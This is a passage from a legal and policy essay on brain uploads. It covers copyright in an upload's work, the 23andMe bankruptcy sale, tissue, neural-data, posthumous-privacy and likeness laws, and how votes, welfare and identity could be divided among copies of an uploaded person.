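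To get a copyright, the company could argue that Ruth's instance is a human author. That would contradict its claim in bankruptcy court that she is software, and her lawyer could point this out to both the court and the Copyright Office. A safer course would be to name a manager as the author. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* observes that, under the ruling, a person who uses AI to make a work can still get a copyright, and expects the human-author rule to have little practical effect. But a manager who only asked for a guide to contract law would have contributed very little to it. Foley Hoag's *D.C. Circuit Holds that AI-Generated Artwork is Ineligible for Copyright Protection* (2025) notes that the court did not decide how much human involvement is enough, and that another appeals court had already reached a similar conclusion about patents for inventions by AI.

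Ruth's instance fits the court's reasoning less neatly than Thaler's machine did. The court reasoned partly that the Copyright Act refers to an author's lifespan, family and nationality, which machines lack. Ruth had a nationality, a husband and a daughter, but her lifespan is harder to determine. Copyright usually lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so if her instance counted as the same author, a book it wrote 40 years after Ruth died would get only 30 years of protection. If the law treated her as still alive, the 70 years might never start. Mostly IP History's *Some Initial Thoughts on the DC Circuit's Rejection of AI Authorship* (2025) quotes a passage in which the judges imagine "creative non-humans capable of responding to economic incentives", give the android Data from *Star Trek* as an example, and leave such questions to Congress and the Copyright Office.

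In Britain, by contrast, a 1988 statute covers written works that a computer generates with no human author. The legal author is the person who made the arrangements necessary to create the work, which here would probably be the company. The government has consulted on abolishing this rule, but while it stands, Ruth's guide could belong to the company in London and to nobody in New York. Most of her income would be safe either way, because clients pay for advice about their own contracts and don't want to publish it. Creditors hoping to profit from an uploaded novelist would face more risk, because a novelist's income depends on copyright.

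### The sale of 23andMe

The closest real case is the bankruptcy sale of 23andMe, a genetic-testing company that held its customers' DNA data. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, after hackers had obtained data on about seven million customers. Bidding opened at $52 million. The drug company Regeneron bid $256 million but lost to a $305 million offer from TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had set up to buy the company. Only one earlier American bankruptcy sale of this kind is known to have included genetic data, and nobody objected to it on privacy grounds.

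This time more than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected, many of them in *The States' Objection to the Debtors' Proposed Sale of Customers' Assets* (2025). Fortune (2025) quotes the states' argument that such data cannot be changed or replaced if someone misuses it, and that it represents one customer's identity "and no other human being". Both points apply even more strongly to a brain scan, since identical twins share most of their DNA but not their memories.

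In *In re 23andMe Holding Co*, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri approved the sale on 27 June 2025. But the judge rejected 23andMe's argument that, if its privacy policy allowed a sale, federal bankruptcy law overrode any state law restricting it. He pointed out that a trustee can't ignore the laws on selling firearms, bald eagles or human organs, and he saw no reason to treat personal data differently. A state ban on selling brain scans would probably bind a trustee too, which would help Ruth's family.

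The state laws nevertheless failed to stop the sale. California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah, the five states still fighting it, all require a genetic-testing company to get a customer's separate consent before transferring the customer's data. 23andMe planned to move the data to a new subsidiary, then sell the subsidiary to TTAM. The judge held that a move within the corporate family, made to keep the business going, was not the kind of transfer those laws were meant to stop. The later sale of the subsidiary needed no consent either, because the laws did not regulate who could own a testing company. He added that 23andMe could have reached the same result without moving any data, by reorganising itself under TTAM's ownership, though this might have cost another $20 million. The staffing firm could likewise buy the company instead of the scans, and a law that controlled only the sale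 of scans would not prevent it.

Texas also relied on its own law, which gives people a property right in their DNA samples and test results, with exclusive control over their use. The judge accepted that 23andMe could sell only its own interest and that Texans would keep theirs. But he held that people exercise control by doing something, such as deleting an account, and that a customer who does nothing has not refused. About 1.9 million customers, roughly one in eight, had deleted their accounts since the bankruptcy began, but the 500 people in Ruth's position could not do the same because they are all dead.

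The judge recognised that dead customers couldn't opt out. Neil Richards, the law professor who served as the case's privacy ombudsman, suggested letting next of kin delete a dead customer's data. The judge thought this might well be a good idea, but he had little evidence about the company's existing practice and declined to impose it. The right to delete is also a strange way to protect an upload. Someone who deletes a DNA profile loses a report about their ancestors, but if Ruth's daughter deleted the only scan to keep it from the staffing firm, she would never be able to speak to her mother's upload again.

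Richards preferred to ask every customer for consent. The judge refused to require this, partly because customers would be dealing with the same staff under the same privacy policy, and partly because the parties would probably switch to the reorganisation, which required no consent. He also declined to make TTAM act in customers' best interests, because nobody was responsible for deciding what that duty required or for enforcing it. He suggested that Richards take the idea to legislators.

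TTAM did accept conditions. White and Williams' *Bankruptcy Court Issues Order Approving 23andMe Sale*, a law firm's summary, lists a permanent right to delete data or withdraw from research, an email to customers at least two business days before the sale closed, and limits on passing the data to later buyers. The court also ordered outside audits. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office expects these terms to make the buyer, now called 23andMe Research Institute, a safer custodian, according to its *Attorney General Ellison reaches multistate settlement of bankruptcy claims against 23andMe* (2026).

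California kept fighting after the sale. The objectors lost an early decision on appeal, according to *23andMe Wins Eighth Circuit Decision Allowing Sale to Move Forward* by Paul, Weiss, 23andMe's own lawyers. Atkins (2026) reports in *23andMe Beats Calif.'s Bankruptcy Sale Privacy Challenge* that a federal judge rejected California's case on 29 September 2026, partly because the state lacked standing. Knauth reports in *California settles 23andMe data breach claims for $6 million* that California agreed in October to drop further appeals for $6 million, which also settled its data breach claims. The deal still needed court approval, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation* (2026).

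The ruling would be a weak precedent for the staffing firm. The judge approved the sale largely because so little would change for customers, whereas starting 500 stored people and hiring them out would change nearly everything. He also warned that the same laws could still forbid moving the data to an affiliate that sold drugs. But those laws cover genetic tests, and privacy law may not protect a brain scan in the same way.

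A single scan could also be worth far more than one customer was to TTAM, which paid about $23 for each remaining customer and could afford to lose many of them. On the invented figures used earlier, Ruth's copies could earn $112 million in their first year, more than the company's entire debt. A buyer might want only a few of the 500 scans and would pay much less if the families of those few people could delete them.

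### Copying, editing and deleting

In practice, whoever has a readable copy of the file, working software and a machine to run it on controls the upload. The readable copy is the hardest of these to replace. A company can buy more servers and write another emulator, but nobody can scan Ruth again. If her daughter held the only key to an encrypted scan, the company would own disks it couldn't read. The key would give her much less power once the company was running an instance, because an ordinary computer has to decrypt a program's data to run it.

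If an upload is only a thing, a host that controls the file could lawfully do most of what it liked with it, apart from any limits in the law on privacy, human tissue or a person's likeness. Copying or editing Ruth would infringe no copyright in her brain, though the contract might forbid either, and the emulator's licence might limit how many instances could run at once. Her family would find a secret edit very hard to detect. Deleting her would breach the contract if the host had promised to store her. Outside bankruptcy, a judge might order the host to keep a unique file, since money is a poor substitute for it. In an American bankruptcy, the trustee can usually abandon the contract and treat the family's loss as one more debt. If a court valued that loss at $200,000 and creditors received 10% of what they were owed, the daughter would get $20,000.

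The wording of Ruth's contract could still make a difference. If the company merely promised not to copy her and then broke that promise, bankruptcy tends to leave her with only a claim for money. But a bankrupt company can't sell more rights than it had, so Ruth would have done better to hand over her scan as confidential information, for storage only. A buyer who knew about that restriction could be liable for ignoring it, even if nobody owned the information. The staffing firm could then store the 500 files it bought, but might not be allowed to run them.

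## What control would the scanned person and their heirs have?

Suppose the staffing firm buys the 500 scans, ignores the condition that Ruth's was for storage only, and puts her to work. Ruth's daughter sues, relying on laws that already protect people's bodies, brain data, personal information and looks. She doesn't claim to own the file or argue that the instance is a person. Legislators and judges made those laws with other problems in mind, and some fit an upload better than others.

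| Body of law | Who holds the right | Does it survive death? | Could it stop copying, running or editing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue and remains | The person, then an executor, relatives or whoever received the body as a gift | Yes | It could prevent the scan but would do little afterwards |
| Brain data | Living people whose nervous systems someone has measured | Probably not | It covers recordings made in life, but probably not a scan of a dead brain |
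| Personal data in Europe | Living people | Only where national law provides for it | In some countries, heirs or instructions left by the dead could force deletion |
| Likeness | The person, then heirs or whoever bought the right | Often, for between 10 and 70 years | It could stop public use of a voice or face, but not private copying, running or editing |

### From tissue to file

Scanning a brain requires having it, so whoever can withhold the tissue can prevent the upload. Their control is much weaker once someone else has the tissue. The leading American decision on this is the Supreme Court of California's *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990).

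John Moore had leukaemia. In 1976 his doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen but did not mention that he had arranged to use part of it for research. For the next seven years Moore travelled from Seattle to give more blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm, believing that his health required it. When he asked whether his cells were worth money, the researchers told him they were not. Meanwhile Golde had grown a self-reproducing cell line from Moore's cells, the university had patented it, and a biotechnology company had agreed to pay at least $330,000 and give Golde the rights to 75,000 shares. These were Moore's allegations, which the court had to assume were true at that stage of the case.

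The court let Moore sue Golde for hiding his interests, but not for "conversion", which means interfering with someone else's property. The judges doubted that Moore still owned the cells after they left his body, and said he could not own the patented cell line because it was "factually and legally distinct" from them. They also worried that ownership claims would make each sample "a ticket in a litigation lottery", exposing innocent scientists to lawsuits in every laboratory that received the cells.

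This decision would help Ruth's host. A scan differs from a brain even more than a cell line differs from a spleen, because it contains no cells. The duty to disclose wouldn't help Ruth or her heirs much, since it applies to a doctor who is asking a patient to agree to treatment. The court held that the university, the other researcher and the companies owed Moore no such duty themselves, and a staffing firm that bought Ruth's scan after her death would be even less like a treating doctor than they were.

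One part of the court's reasoning favours Ruth. Moore had compared his cells to a face, because California already let people sue over the commercial use of their likeness. The court answered that the immune-system chemicals the researchers wanted were the same in everybody, and that the genetic material behind them was no more unique to Moore than the number of vertebrae in his spine. Ruth's scan, by contrast, is valuable because a client who wants Ruth can't make do with somebody else. Justice Stanley Mosk, who dissented, thought Moore at least had the right to do with his own tissue whatever the defendants did with it. A court that took Mosk's view might give Ruth's estate a share of what her copies earned.

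The family of Henrietta Lacks has had more success, though without a ruling. In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cells from her tumour without her knowledge. She died that year, but the cells, called HeLa, became the first human cells to reproduce indefinitely in a laboratory, and scientists have copied them ever since. Her estate has sued four companies, and three have settled on confidential terms: Thermo Fisher in 2023, Novartis in February 2026 and Viatris in March 2026. The estate's lawyers, Seeger Weiss, say the case against the fourth, Ultragenyx, is still active.

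The estate relied on "unjust enrichment", a claim that someone should hand over gains it would be unfair to keep. WTOP News' *Novartis settles with Henrietta Lacks’ estate over use of her ‘stolen’ cells* (2026) reports that the estate wanted all of Novartis's net profit from commercialising the cells. Brittain's *Viatris Settles Lawsuit Over Use of Maryland Woman’s Cells in Drug Research* (2026) reports that it also asked for an order to stop Viatris using them without permission. The New Republic's *Biotech Firm Is Paying Up Big-Time to Henrietta Lacks’s Family* says Thermo Fisher argued that the family had waited too long and that countless other companies used the cells without paying. None of the settlements decided whether that defence was valid, but they suggest that a company which knows how its material was obtained may prefer to pay rather than defend itself in public. A firm running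 stolen scans would face similar pressure.

Families are in a stronger position when someone sells physical remains. ABC News' *Harvard agrees to $53M settlement over body parts stolen* (2026) reports that Harvard Medical School will pay $53 million to settle a class action over its former morgue manager's illegal sale of human remains. If an employee of the storage company sold slices of Ruth's brain, her daughter could bring much the same complaint. Her position would be weaker if the employee sold a copy of the scan, because all the slices would still be in storage.

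### Who decides about a preserved brain?

Disputes over cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, come closer to uploading because the dead person wanted to come back. Orville Richardson, a pharmacist in Iowa, paid the cryonics organisation Alcor $53,500 in 2004 and signed papers donating his remains so that Alcor could freeze his head. His brother and sister told him they would have nothing to do with the plan. He later developed dementia, and they took charge of his affairs. He died in February 2009, and they buried him two days later without telling Alcor. In April they wrote to Alcor to ask for his money back, and Alcor then asked for his body.

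The Iowa Court of Appeals ruled for Alcor in *Alcor Life Extension Foundation v. Richardson* (2010). The judges treated the arrangement as an "anatomical gift", the legal form used to donate organs or leave a body to research. They had some doubt, because donors don't normally pay the recipient or hope to benefit themselves, and they invited the legislature to clarify the law. But if it was a gift, only Richardson could revoke it, and Alcor's rights took priority over everyone else's. The court held that his siblings should have to sign an application to exhume him. They objected that this was pointless, since Alcor accepted that the procedure would not work after so long in the ground. The Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Court Upholds Head-Freezing Contract* reports that the court declined to make the "scientific and philosophical judgments" this objection required.

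Ruth could therefore use an anatomical gift to override her family's objections to uploading. The same rule would prevent her daughter from revoking the gift if the recipient turned out to be a bad choice. The rule covers bodies and body parts, so once the company had turned the brain into a file, neither the gift nor Iowa's general ban on trading in body parts would clearly govern what it could do with the file.

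English law gives the dead less control. In the High Court of Justice's *Re JS (Disposal of Body)* (2016), a 14-year-old girl dying of cancer asked the court to ensure that her mother could have her body frozen after she died. Her grandparents had raised about £37,000 for it. Her father, whom she had not seen since 2008, first opposed the plan, then accepted it, then attached conditions. She was too young to make a will appointing her mother as executor.

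Mr Justice Peter Jackson restated an old rule that a dead body is not property and that nobody has a right to dictate what happens to their own body after death. A dead person's wishes may carry weight, but they can't bind anyone. He therefore gave the decision to the mother, putting her in sole charge of her daughter's estate from the moment of death and forbidding the father to interfere. He emphasised that he was neither approving cryonics nor ordering anybody to carry it out. The girl died eleven days after his oral ruling, knowing her mother would go ahead.

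Her father was the one who worried about what would happen to her, writing that if doctors revived her in 200 years, she might find no relatives, might not remember things, and might "be left in a desperate situation". The judge said he understood these misgivings but had to decide only who would look after her body. A court deciding who would look after Ruth's brain would probably also limit itself to that question, and could settle the family's dispute without considering how her instances would live.

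The Human Tissue Authority, the regulator for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, advised the judge that its governing Act did not cover the plan. The Act deals with material that includes human cells, so it would apply to some uses of the slices left over from scanning Ruth's brain, but not to the scan.

### Do neural data laws cover a dead brain?

Chile has gone furthest in protecting information about the brain. In 2021 it amended its constitution to require special protection for brain activity and information derived from it. Former senator Guido Girardi then sued Emotiv, an American company that sells a wireless headset called the Insight. Context reports that Girardi had proposed the amendment. Cornejo-Plaza (2024) describes the headset as collecting information about the brain's electrical activity. According to OlarteMoure's *Historic data protection ruling*, Girardi alleged that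 Emotiv had not obtained informed consent, did not let users delete their data and had not looked after the data properly.

On 9 August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court unanimously ordered Emotiv to erase Girardi's data. It held that storing the data violated his rights to mental integrity and privacy, as Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* explains. A ruling against storage alone would be very useful to someone who wanted a company to give up a scan. But Girardi was alive and his headset had measured a working brain, whereas Ruth's brain had no activity when the company scanned it. Her lawyer could reply, though no court has considered the argument, that a map of her synapses is "derived from" brain activity because a lifetime of activity shapes them.

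The American laws leave less room to protect a scan of a preserved brain. Colorado and California both added neural data to their privacy statutes in 2024, and Montana followed in 2025. California protects information that comes from "measuring the activity" of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system, and Colorado's definition is almost the same. Connecticut's version, which took effect in July 2026, covers only the central nervous system but also depends on measuring activity. An electron microscope scan of chemically fixed tissue measures structure rather than activity, so it may fall outside these definitions.

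Colorado also protects a wider category called "biological data", which includes data about a person's neural "properties" and "compositions". A wiring diagram could well qualify, but only if somebody uses it, or means to use it, to identify people. The staffing firm already knows who Ruth is and wants her to review contracts, so the law may not cover her scan.

These laws would have given Ruth some power before she died. Any recordings of her living brain made to tune the model would plainly be neural data. If she had changed her mind while alive, she could have asked the company to delete them, which might have left it with a scan that nobody could run properly. Her daughter probably could not make the same request later. The California and Colorado laws give these rights to consumers who are residents of the state, and neither provides for heirs to inherit them. The daughter could not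 easily sue, either, because Colorado leaves enforcement to public prosecutors and California lets consumers sue only over certain data breaches.

The host of a running upload could record the activity of every emulated neuron. To classify these recordings as neural data, a court would have to decide that a simulated nervous system belongs to an "individual" or a "consumer", which again raises the question of whether the instance is a person.

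UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology is broader. The UN agency's member states adopted it, and it took effect on 12 November 2025, according to Smedley (2025). Inside Privacy describes it as a rights-based framework that covers neurotechnology products from design to disposal. Health Tech World's *Unesco adopts global standards on neurotech 'wild west'* (2025) counts more than 100 recommendations, including some on remote possibilities such as companies advertising to people in their dreams. Drafts defined neural data as information about the structure of the nervous system as well as its activity, which suits a scan made after death much better than anything in the American statutes. But the Recommendation isn't legally binding, so Ruth's daughter could quote it to a legislator but could not enforce it against the host.

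### Personal data after death

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people see the data that organisations hold about them, correct it, and in some circumstances have it erased. These would be strong powers over a scan, but the GDPR's introductory text excludes the data of the dead and lets each member state make its own rules for it. The drafters had good reason to leave the subject alone, because European countries have never agreed on whether privacy outlasts the person, and inheritance is largely a matter for national law.

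National rules on dead people's data differ. Denmark applies the GDPR for ten years after a person's death. France lets people leave instructions about storing, deleting or disclosing their data and choose someone to carry them out. A company can't cancel this right in its terms of use. Spain lets relatives and heirs see, correct or delete the data unless the dead person prohibited it. Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, protects only living people.

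A French Ruth would be better off than most because she could instruct the company to delete her scan rather than sell it, though she would have to foresee the problem. If a Danish Ruth died in 2026, her protection would run out in 2036. The surveyed neuroscientists gave even odds of a human emulation by 2125, 89 years later.

Where the law doesn't protect dead people's data, their heirs may gain access to it. A 15-year-old girl was hit and killed by an underground train in Berlin in 2012, and her parents wanted to read her Facebook messages to find out whether she had killed herself. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in their favour. It held that they had inherited her contract with Facebook, much as they would have inherited her letters and diaries, and that the GDPR did not prevent them from reading the messages. Under German law, Ruth's daughter might inherit the storage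 contract in the same way. She could then look into her mother's mind, as far as anyone could read it, even if Ruth would not have wanted that.

The daughter may also have rights. Under the GDPR, personal data is any information relating to an identifiable living person, and the same information can relate to several people. In *Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the EU's highest court held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data as well as the examiner's. Ruth's memories of her daughter's childhood relate to the daughter just as clearly. Nobody can yet find a memory in a scan, so a court might say that the stored file identifies only Ruth. The daughter's argument is stronger once an instance of Ruth is running, because a client can then ask her about her family.

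This right would be awkward to use. If Ruth's daughter demanded that the host erase data about her, the host would have to edit Ruth so that she forgot she had a child. If the host couldn't edit that precisely, it might offer to delete Ruth entirely. Ruth's husband, clients and old school friends could each make the same demand.

### A voice and a face

Legislators have recently focused most on digital replicas, and their laws on replicas come closest to addressing the daughter's complaint that a company is making money from a copy of her mother.

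| Law or proposal | Whose likeness | Protection after death | Main uses restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act (2024) | Any individual's | Ten years, then until heirs make no commercial use of it for two years | Advertising, making a voice or likeness public, and tools mainly for producing unauthorised ones |
| California | People whose identity had commercial value when they died or because they died | 70 years | Advertising and merchandise, and replicas in films and recordings |
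| New York | The same, but with replica rules only for performers | 40 years | Advertising and merchandise, and replicas in scripted works and live music |
| Denmark (proposed in 2025) | Anyone's | 50 years | Sharing realistic imitations with the public |
| NO FAKES bill in the US Congress (reintroduced in 2025) | Anyone's | Ten years, renewable up to 70 | Publishing unauthorised replicas, and services designed to make them |

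Tennessee's law is the most promising for an ordinary person such as Ruth. It gives every individual a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. According to Orrick's summary, it also allows lawsuits against anyone who knowingly makes an unauthorised voice or likeness available to the public. If the staffing firm sold video calls with Ruth in her voice, her daughter would have a good case. In California and New York, her daughter would first have to show that the identity of a contract lawyer like Ruth was worth money.

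But an upload does not need to look or sound like anyone. California's law and the NO FAKES bill both define a digital replica as a highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as someone's voice or visual likeness. An instance that reviews contracts by text has neither. The ELVIS Act's rule about tools would not obviously reach emulation software either, since the software's main purpose is to run a brain. The host could make 1,000 copies of Ruth, run them day and night, and adjust their motives without reproducing her voice or appearance.

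These laws exist to protect a person's voice, but they might give the host a reason to edit Ruth. If her own voice would expose the firm to a lawsuit, the easiest precaution is to replace it with a generic one.

Legislators have also tried to stop people from signing away their likeness too easily. Since January 2025, California has refused to enforce a contract term that lets a digital replica do work the person would otherwise have done in person, if both the contract fails to describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the person had no lawyer or union to negotiate for them. New York has a similar rule. Neither state limits how many years a license can last. The NO FAKES bill would let a living adult license a replica for at most ten years at a time, and a child for at most five.

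None of this would help much the instances of Ruth who wake up remembering that she sold ten years of their work. She had good advice when she signed, and ten years is the bill's limit. That limit counts calendar years, doesn't restrict the number of copies, and would apply only to her voice and looks, the least valuable things she sold.

Under the NO FAKES bill, heirs could renew the right ten years after the person's death only if they had been making active public use of the likeness. In Tennessee, the right can lapse in much the same way. This rule makes sense for singers, because it frees images that no one is exploiting. But Ruth's daughter wants nobody to exploit her mother, and to keep the power to refuse, she might have to license Ruth's face to somebody every few years.

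### When the heirs and the upload disagree

So far the daughter and the instance have wanted the same thing. None of the four bodies of law was designed for a disagreement between the two, and all of them would give the decision to the daughter, another heir or Ruth's earlier instructions.

Suppose an instance of Ruth escapes from the staffing firm and starts giving talks about its experience in Ruth's voice. In Tennessee, that voice now belongs to her estate. If Ruth's daughter finds the talks distressing, or has sold the rights to a film company, she or the buyer could ask a court to stop them. The instance's use of the voice would count as unauthorised unless a judge accepted that the instance was Ruth.

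The French instructions could lead to a worse result. Suppose Ruth, fearing exploitation, had left an instruction to delete her data if her scan ever changed owners. The firm starts her anyway, and the instance finds that she likes being alive. The person Ruth appointed then presents a valid instruction to delete the file. The instance has no way to object under data protection law, because it treats her as data.

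The remedies sought in earlier disputes over bodies and data are poorly suited to a conscious upload. Moore and the Lacks estate wanted money, Girardi wanted deletion, and the relatives in the cryonics cases wanted custody of a body. A court can grant any of these without harming a spleen, a data file or a corpse. But paying the estate would leave a conscious upload working for nothing, deletion might kill it, and a transfer of custody would give it a new host. An instance would more likely ask for wages, time off, or a promise that nobody will restart it from the original scan. Heirs could not obtain these by proving that the host had infringed the dead person's rights.

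Heirs can still help, because someone else has to bring the lawsuit while the law treats the instance as a thing. A daughter who loves her mother is better than no one in that role, but this protection depends on affection and on money. Ruth might have no surviving family, or her heir might be glad to take half of what her copies earned.

### Protecting continuity

In a conference paper, Tirkey (2026) proposes a way to connect these scattered rules. Tirkey argues that legal systems tie personhood to biological existence, and so have few means of governing whatever part of a person persists as information. The proposed "Continuity-Based Legal Personhood Framework" draws on US, EU and Indian law and covers digital replicas, posthumous data and technologies for preserving the mind. Its five principles are identity continuity, informational integrity and control, future-oriented consent, human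 dignity, and algorithmic accountability.

Informational integrity would be the most useful of these for Ruth. The laws her daughter tried barely cover a host that secretly alters a scan, and a duty to keep the record of a person intact would fill that gap. Future-oriented consent might require the company to ask Ruth specifically about uploading, instead of relying on a broad permission for "research". Accountability could require the host to log each copy and edit and to show the log to someone. A single framework might also keep protection from lapsing when the brain becomes a file, which is the point where the tissue cases stop helping.

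The framework is still an outline, and because it would extend existing laws and regulators, each country would have to decide who may sue, for what, and for how long after a death. It is harder to say whether Ruth's consent can bind her copies at all than whether she gave it with the future in mind.

Tirkey also keeps human legal personhood separate from AI systems, while recognising that a computational representation of a human may continue to have social, economic and legal significance. That distinction works well for a chatbot trained on Ruth's letters, which is plainly an AI system. It is harder to apply to an upload, which is a computational representation of Ruth but may also be somebody with a life of its own. Suppose an instance has run for six years, speaks Portuguese, has lost Ruth's religious faith and no longer answers to her name. If the law protects the integrity of Ruth's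 identity, her family could argue that this instance has corrupted the record and that the host ought to restore the original.

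## How would rights be divided among copies?

A law against torture could protect 1,000 copies of an uploaded person as easily as one, because protecting one copy takes nothing from the others. Many other rights depend on people being impossible to copy. Each vote counts for less when more people can vote, an estate is a fixed sum, and a marriage is usually between two people. If legislators simply declared every copy a legal person, rules like these would fail as soon as someone copied herself to exploit them.

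### The night before an election

Imagine a town of 1,000 voters, including Ruth, an upload who owns herself, that is about to vote on cheap electricity for data centres. Ruth and 399 others support the plan, and 600 oppose it. The night before the vote, Ruth makes 1,001 copies of herself, who all agree with her. If each copy costs $2 an hour to run, an invented rate, running them all for a day costs about $48,000.

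| Rule | Votes for and against tomorrow | The same vote in 18 years, if nobody changes their mind |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per instance | 1,401 to 600 | 1,401 to 600 |
| One vote shared by all copies of a scanned person | 400 to 600 | 400 to 600 |
| New copies wait 18 years | 400 to 600 | 1,401 to 600 |

There is a serious case for *one vote per instance*, since each copy has to obey the town's laws and has its own life to lose. But the rule would let anyone who can afford enough copies buy an election. Ruth would have won by 1,002 to 999 even if all her neighbours had opposed her. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the making of such minds. But in *Ideas wanted*, a discussion of upload democracy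 on the online forum LessWrong, one participant predicted that licensing copies would produce either a huge majority of unlicensed copies without votes or an illegal underworld that the government brutally represses.

The *shared vote* comes from *3. Uploading*, an essay on the same forum. It argues that uploads would resent being second-class citizens as much as anyone, so they need human rights, but that the law should count only the original biological individual. All of Ruth's copies would share one vote, one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth. If the biological Ruth had survived the scan, she would have to share with them too. The essay leaves open how to divide the vote. Each instance could cast 1/1,002 of it, or they could hold a private ballot and let the majority decide how to cast the whole vote.

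This rule works well soon after copying but badly 30 years later. By then the 1,002 instances may have different jobs, friends and politics, but they would still share one vote. If copies of 1,000 scanned people came to do most of the world's work, roughly as Hanson imagines, they would have only 1,000 votes between them. An enemy could also use the rule against Ruth by starting 1,000 stolen copies of her, which would shrink her vote to about a thousandth.

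*3. Uploading* defends equality partly on the practical ground that even a few disaffected people with the right skills could sabotage a high-tech society. A reader wondered whether this applies to uploads, since their hosts could switch troublemakers off or copy them less often. That possibility is a good reason not to base an upload's rights on its power to cause trouble.

The *waiting period* is based on a comparison between copies and children. Parents may teach a child their values, but the child can't vote for 18 years. A participant in *Ideas wanted* hoped that copies would have diverged from the original by the time they could vote. Another replied that people could design copies not to diverge, and that competition would favour such copies. A further reply was that a wait would at least stop people from multiplying just before an election and merging again afterwards. That is true,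 but somebody willing to wait 18 years could still use copies to win an election.

Legislators would also have to decide whether to count calendar years or the years a copy experiences. An upload running 1,000 times faster than a human lives through 18 years in less than a week. But if calendar years count, Ruth could pause her copies on their first day and wake them on election morning, still almost identical to her. Legislators could require both calendar time and running time, or test directly whether a copy had changed. However, one participant observed that a government that decides how copies must differ before they may vote has come close to deciding the policy itself.

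One participant asked whether an upload running at ten times human speed should get ten votes, because a four-year term would feel like 40 years to it. Another answered that this would give more power to the rich, who can buy speed.

A combination would probably work better than any of the three rules alone. New copies could share their maker's vote at first, and each could gain a full vote after enough years of living separately. The town would still need some limit on how many copies people made, or Ruth could make many copies and wait for each to gain a full vote.

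### Would people accept the rule for themselves?

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest testing rules that treat digital minds differently by asking whether people would accept the same rules if humans had the same abilities. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably restrict how fast anyone reproduced, perhaps by issuing permits or making parents put up a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, a constitution might require anyone who did so to share their vote with their duplicates. Since people could fairly accept these limits for themselves, the limits may also be fair for uploads.

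In this version the *creator* shares a vote with the copies, so a thief who copied Ruth would dilute his own vote instead of hers. A bond would also have made her scheme much harder. If she had been required to deposit one year's running costs for each copy, she would have needed $17.5 million in advance instead of $48,000.

Welfare payments raise the same problem as votes. If the town divided $20 million a year equally among its 1,000 residents, each would get $20,000. After Ruth copied herself, each of the 2,001 residents would get about $10,000. At $2 an hour, each copy would cost more to run than it received, but if the price fell below about $1.14, each new copy would bring in more than it cost. People would then keep copying themselves until the payment fell to the cost of running an upload, which might be far too little for a human to live on. Shulman and Bostrom think the alternatives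 are to favour humans over minds with an equal claim, or to restrict copying.

*3. Uploading* would reach much the same result in the election, but it disagrees with Bostrom and Shulman about the copies' moral worth. If a host tortures 1,000 copies of Ruth, the essay's rule gives them one unit of moral worth between them. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one, so 1,000 copies in pain would be about 1,000 times as bad as one. Their view is more plausible here, because the practical reason to limit Ruth's votes, that she could use them to take over the town, does not apply to her copies' pain.

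In the LessWrong discussion of the *Propositions*, a reply that appears to come from one of the authors describes the list as "the wreckage of an abandoned book project". The reply answers a post, *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, which argues that the list is too anthropomorphic and applies the ideas of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to minds they don't fit. This objection is weaker for uploads, which start out with human minds, but ideas about human rights begin to fail when minds can be copied.

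### One person in several places

Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer who founded Sirius radio and the drug company United Therapeutics, has campaigned for the rights of what she calls "mindclones". These would be built from a person's posts, videos and messages, so they would begin as digital replicas, not uploads, but she believes they would be conscious. Rothblatt's *Human Rights for Cyberconscious Beings* (2015) warns that without protective laws, a creator may close or delete such a program at will, and predicts that the programs will beg for their lives. In Hiscott's interview *Martine Rothblatt explains the future of mindclones*, Rothblatt says she doesn't want to repeat the centuries of oppression that African Americans, women, and gay and lesbian people have suffered.

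Rothblatt would, by default, give all versions of a person a single legal identity. In *The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person* (2012), she argues that versions with different experiences can remain one person, because even a single brain contains conflicting feelings. A person and their mindclone would cast the same vote and receive the same jury summons, according to *Would You Clone Your Mind to Live Forever?*, The Escapist's review of her 2014 book *Virtually Human*.

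The comparison between copies and a single conflicted mind is weak, because a person torn between two candidates has to settle on one before voting, while nothing forces two copies in different cities to agree. If only one of them sat through a trial, only that one would be fit to deliver the verdict.

Rothblatt's blog post *What If the Mindware Is Buggy* (2010) sets three conditions for officially recognizing that a copy shares the original's identity. The biological original must swear, after at least a year, that the mindclone has the same personality, memories and values. The data and software must meet government standards. One or more psychologists may also have to confirm the match, after spending perhaps an hour a week with both for a year. At that rate, certifying Ruth's 1,001 copies would take about 52,000 hours. A conscious program that fails the test is its creator's responsibility,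 much like a child, until it qualifies as an independent adult.

A version that no longer wants to share could ask a court for a "no fault" separation, modelled on divorce, with psychologists testifying that it has become a different person. In 2012 Rothblatt expected this to be rare, but she later told Hiscott that it might happen as often as half the time. If separations were that common, her rule that copies share a single vote would do little more than delay separate votes until a psychologist had testified. Ruth could then gain votes by sending her copies to court a few years before an election.

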